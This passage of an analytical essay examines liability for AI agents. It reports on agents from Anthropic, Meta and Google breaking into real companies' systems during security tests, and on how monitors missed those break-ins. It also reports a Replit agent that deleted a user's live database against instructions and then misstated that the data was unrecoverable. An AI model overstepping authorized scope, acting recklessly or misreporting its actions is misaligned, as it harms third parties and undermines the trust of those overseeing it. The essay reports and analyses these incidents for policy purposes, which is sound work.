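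Anthropic now attributes the incidents to two faults in the models as well as to the open connection. One is biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way lets it continue. The other is recklessness, a willingness to do harm to finish a task. Anthropic found no attempt by the models to hide anything and no goal beyond the exercise.

It also thinks these behaviours are unlikely in ordinary use, when nobody is telling Claude to attack something. That should be more reassuring to a shop whose agent issues refunds than to a penetration tester, whose agent is told to attack something. Claude Fable 5's cyber safeguards would have blocked the three incidents that Anthropic studied closely, but trusted-access programs exist to loosen such safeguards.

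### Logs that nobody had read

Anthropic had the evidence of all four incidents from the start, but it didn't find the Opus 4.6 incident, which happened in January, until August. It found the other three on July 24, a day after it began searching 141,006 test runs. It started that search because OpenAI had just disclosed that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face. Anthropic had reached two of the three organizations in the July report by the time it published, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

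Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* helps explain the delay. The problem arose in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. The logs of a hacking test are also full of attacks that the model is supposed to make, so software that looks for suspicious activity flags nearly everything. A penetration-testing firm reviewing its own agent's logs would have the same difficulty.

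Automated review can also fail when a monitor relies on the model's own reasoning. Anthropic tried out a new monitor that reads a model's reasoning after a run and looks for sabotage or extreme recklessness. It missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor, too, to treat the environment as simulated. Anthropic's new live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, caught the behaviour reliably.

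Meta and Google had similar trouble with the same contractor, Irregular. Gold's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* reports that Meta's Muse Spark exploited a security flaw at another company after Irregular mistakenly left it with internet access. Sabin's *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini got into three companies' systems in May, guessing passwords in one case and using login details from a public repository in the other two. It stopped once it identified the companies as real. According to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026), Google did not regard this as misalignment and said the companies suffered no damage.

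These cases are not independent of Anthropic's. Irregular traces the disclosures to a single exercise, for which its engineers invented a company name that happened to match a real domain. The number of AI companies involved is therefore weak evidence of how often agents take unauthorized actions. But unintended internet access does not explain every case. The UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access during testing, and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the model took unauthorized actions there as well.

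Nobody at Anthropic, Meta or Google picked these victims, so a threat could have helped only by giving somebody a stronger reason to check the internet connection before the test began.

### A customer who lost his own data

An ordinary customer's agent can also cause damage by accident. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, an investor, was building an application with an AI agent from the programming-tools company Replit. He had told the agent to make no further changes without permission, but it deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. The agent then wrongly told him that he could not recover the data, but he was able to restore it.

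In this case the person giving the instructions was also the victim, so he already had a strong reason to keep the agent under control. He told it not to write to the live database, but he had no way to enforce this because the agent still had write access.

Replit's chief executive apologized and announced that the company would automatically separate customers' development databases from their live ones. Replit could make that change because it controlled the scaffold. Lemkin could have done little about the risk, even if a model provider had verified his identity. The fifth premise is therefore more plausible for a customer who builds an agent than for one who buys it ready-made.

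### How liability can buy care

Accountability can still prevent accidents, even when there is no decision to do harm for it to deter. A trucking company services its brakes partly because it would have to pay for a crash. A customer who will have to pay for an agent's accidents likewise has a reason to limit what the agent can access, test it on a practice network, and have somebody watch it.

Many of these precautions are simple. Anthropic thinks Claude probably would not have gone onto the internet if the prompts had clearly listed which systems were in and out of scope. Anthropic and Irregular could also have tested the connection beforehand and watched the logs during the exercises. Since the incidents, Anthropic has tightened its test environments, expanded its monitoring, and set requirements that outside testers must meet before they run unreleased models without cyber safeguards.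 Having to answer publicly for an accident evidently gave Anthropic reason to take more care, but too late for the organizations Claude had already broken into.

Negligence law is meant to produce such care before anyone is injured. *AB 316* (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025) explains that an injured person must show that the defendant had a duty to take care, breached it, and caused the injury by doing so. A defendant breaches the duty by creating an unreasonable risk of foreseeable harm.

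The American judge Learned Hand offered a way to decide what is unreasonable in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor with nobody aboard. Under Hand's test, a precaution is due when

cost of the precaution < probability of the accident × loss if it happens

Suppose a testing firm gives its agent 250 jobs a year, and the agent would do $500,000 of damage if it accidentally broke into a stranger's system. In Anthropic's first search, 6 of the 141,006 runs involved a break-in, or about 1 in 23,500. At that rate, the firm would have roughly a 1 percent chance of an accident each year and an expected annual loss of about $5,000.

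A firewall that lets the agent reach only the addresses named in the contract might cost $2,000 a year. If it would prevent the accident, a court applying Hand's test would find the firm negligent for leaving it out. Paying engineers $100,000 a year to watch every job might also prevent the accident, but the test does not require this, because the engineers would cost 20 times the expected loss.

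Courts seldom have figures this neat, and they often weigh other considerations too. Still, the test describes fairly well what a sensible firm would do if it expected to pay for the damage. The test also depends on the victim or the court knowing the firm's name, which identity verification can help establish.

### Where the calculation goes wrong

A firm decides whether to buy the firewall by comparing its price with what the firm itself expects to pay for damage. That amount can be much lower than the total expected damage.

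| Firm's situation | Chance of an accident, as the firm sees it | What the firm expects to pay per accident | Expected cost per year | Buys the $2,000 firewall? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the risk and can pay | 1% | $500,000 | $5,000 | Yes |
| Underestimates the risk | 0.1% | $500,000 | $500 | No |
| Has only $50,000 | 1% | $50,000 | $500 | No |
| Only one victim in five finds out | 1% | $100,000 on average | $1,000 | No |

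The risk is easy to underestimate. A firm that has run an agent for two years without an accident has learned almost nothing about whether the yearly chance of one is 1 percent or 0.1 percent. The rate from Anthropic's tests is a poor guide, because those models had no cyber safeguards and many of the runs were unlike a client's job. The firm's risk could be far lower or somewhat higher than that rate.

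The risk also changes with the model. In a new Anthropic exercise that could be solved only by going outside the permitted systems, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 percent of attempts, compared with about 30 percent for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is cautious about these figures because a model may behave differently in a simulation. Still, a customer who switches models could plausibly make an accident much more or less likely without knowing it.

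This ignorance matters less when precautions are cheap. If an engineer can write a list of permitted targets into the agent's instructions in $20 worth of time, and the list would prevent a $500,000 accident, writing it is worthwhile as long as the yearly chance of that accident is above 1 in 25,000. The firm can see that it should do this without a good estimate of the chance, but it needs one to decide about precautions that cost thousands of dollars. The provider is in a much better position to supply that estimate because it can study millions of runs.

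A firm with only $50,000 may understand the risk and still skip the firewall, because the victim would bear most of the $500,000 in damage. Compulsory insurance, like the cover drivers must buy, could correct this. An insurer that would have to pay the full amount has good reason to charge a firm less if it installs the firewall, or to refuse cover if it doesn't.

Discovery is a problem again in the last row of the table. A court would compare the cost of the firewall with the whole expected loss, but only if the victim knew what had happened and sued. The organizations that hadn't noticed Claude's break-in found out from Anthropic. A small firm that found a similar break-in in its own logs would risk a lawsuit by reporting it, and an unscrupulous firm might avoid checking its logs.

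### Who answers under California law

California's AB 316, in force since January 1, 2026, bars defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. Negligence law otherwise leaves room for that defence, which seems well suited to cases involving AI agents. The statute applies to anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff, so it covers both Anthropic, which developed Claude, and a testing firm that uses it.

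The statute changes less than it might seem to. According to the committee's analysis of an earlier draft, nobody seemed to have tried the defence in California, and it probably would not have worked. Air Canada tried a similar defence in Canada after its chatbot wrongly promised a customer a discount. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and the tribunal rejected this.

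TechNet, an industry group, feared that the bill would impose *strict liability*, under which a defendant pays for the harm however careful it was. The committee replied that the bill did not change the basis of liability. A testing firm that took every reasonable precaution can therefore still win a negligence case, and the victim then bears the loss. Strict liability would make the firm pay for those accidents too, which would give it a reason to turn down some risky jobs as well as to take care in the jobs it accepts.

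Defendants can also still dispute causation and foreseeability, according to the text in Counsel Stack's *California § 1714.46*. A firm may not argue that its agent acted on its own, but it may argue that nobody could have foreseen what the agent would do. The committee expected highly autonomous systems to especially strain this part of the law, since some of their actions may not follow from any human design choice.

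That argument gets weaker each time a company discloses an accident. After Anthropic's July report, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler advised organizations deploying agents that the risk was "no longer hypothetical". A firm that gives a hacking agent an open internet connection today will have trouble convincing a court that it could not have foreseen the result.

Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI on September 29, 2026, over the Hugging Face break-in. The suit relies on AB 316 to stop OpenAI from blaming the agents, and on a California computer crime law that covers people who access a system "knowingly and without permission". The knowledge requirement may be hard to meet, because barring OpenAI from blaming its agents doesn't establish that OpenAI knew what they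 were doing. OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit.

The State of California then filed its own lawsuit against OpenAI in November. OpenAI responded that the state appeared to be singling it out, according to Stanciuc's *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (2026).

### The European Commission's inquiries

A regulator can act without waiting for a victim to sue. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce the risks they pose, and the Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce those duties since August 2, 2026. Constantin (2026) writes in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily handed over documents about their agents' break-ins, but that the AI Office reportedly found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information in October. Its requests to leading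 developers covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

The Commission is preparing formal investigations of both companies, according to a Bloomberg report summarized in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The investigations could open in December or slip to January, and could lead to fines of up to 3 percent of a company's yearly sales. Officially, the Commission says only that it is assessing the companies' replies.

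The AI Act may not cover these incidents, because it exempts research and the agents escaped during tests. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the break-ins might still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, but some lawyers doubt it.

A fine of this size would give a provider a strong reason to check its test environments, even if no victim noticed a break-in. But these duties apply to the companies that develop the models. A testing firm that merely uses Claude would not face the same inquiry if its agent accidentally accessed a clinic's server, so its reason to be careful would have to come from the clinic, its insurer or Anthropic's terms of access.
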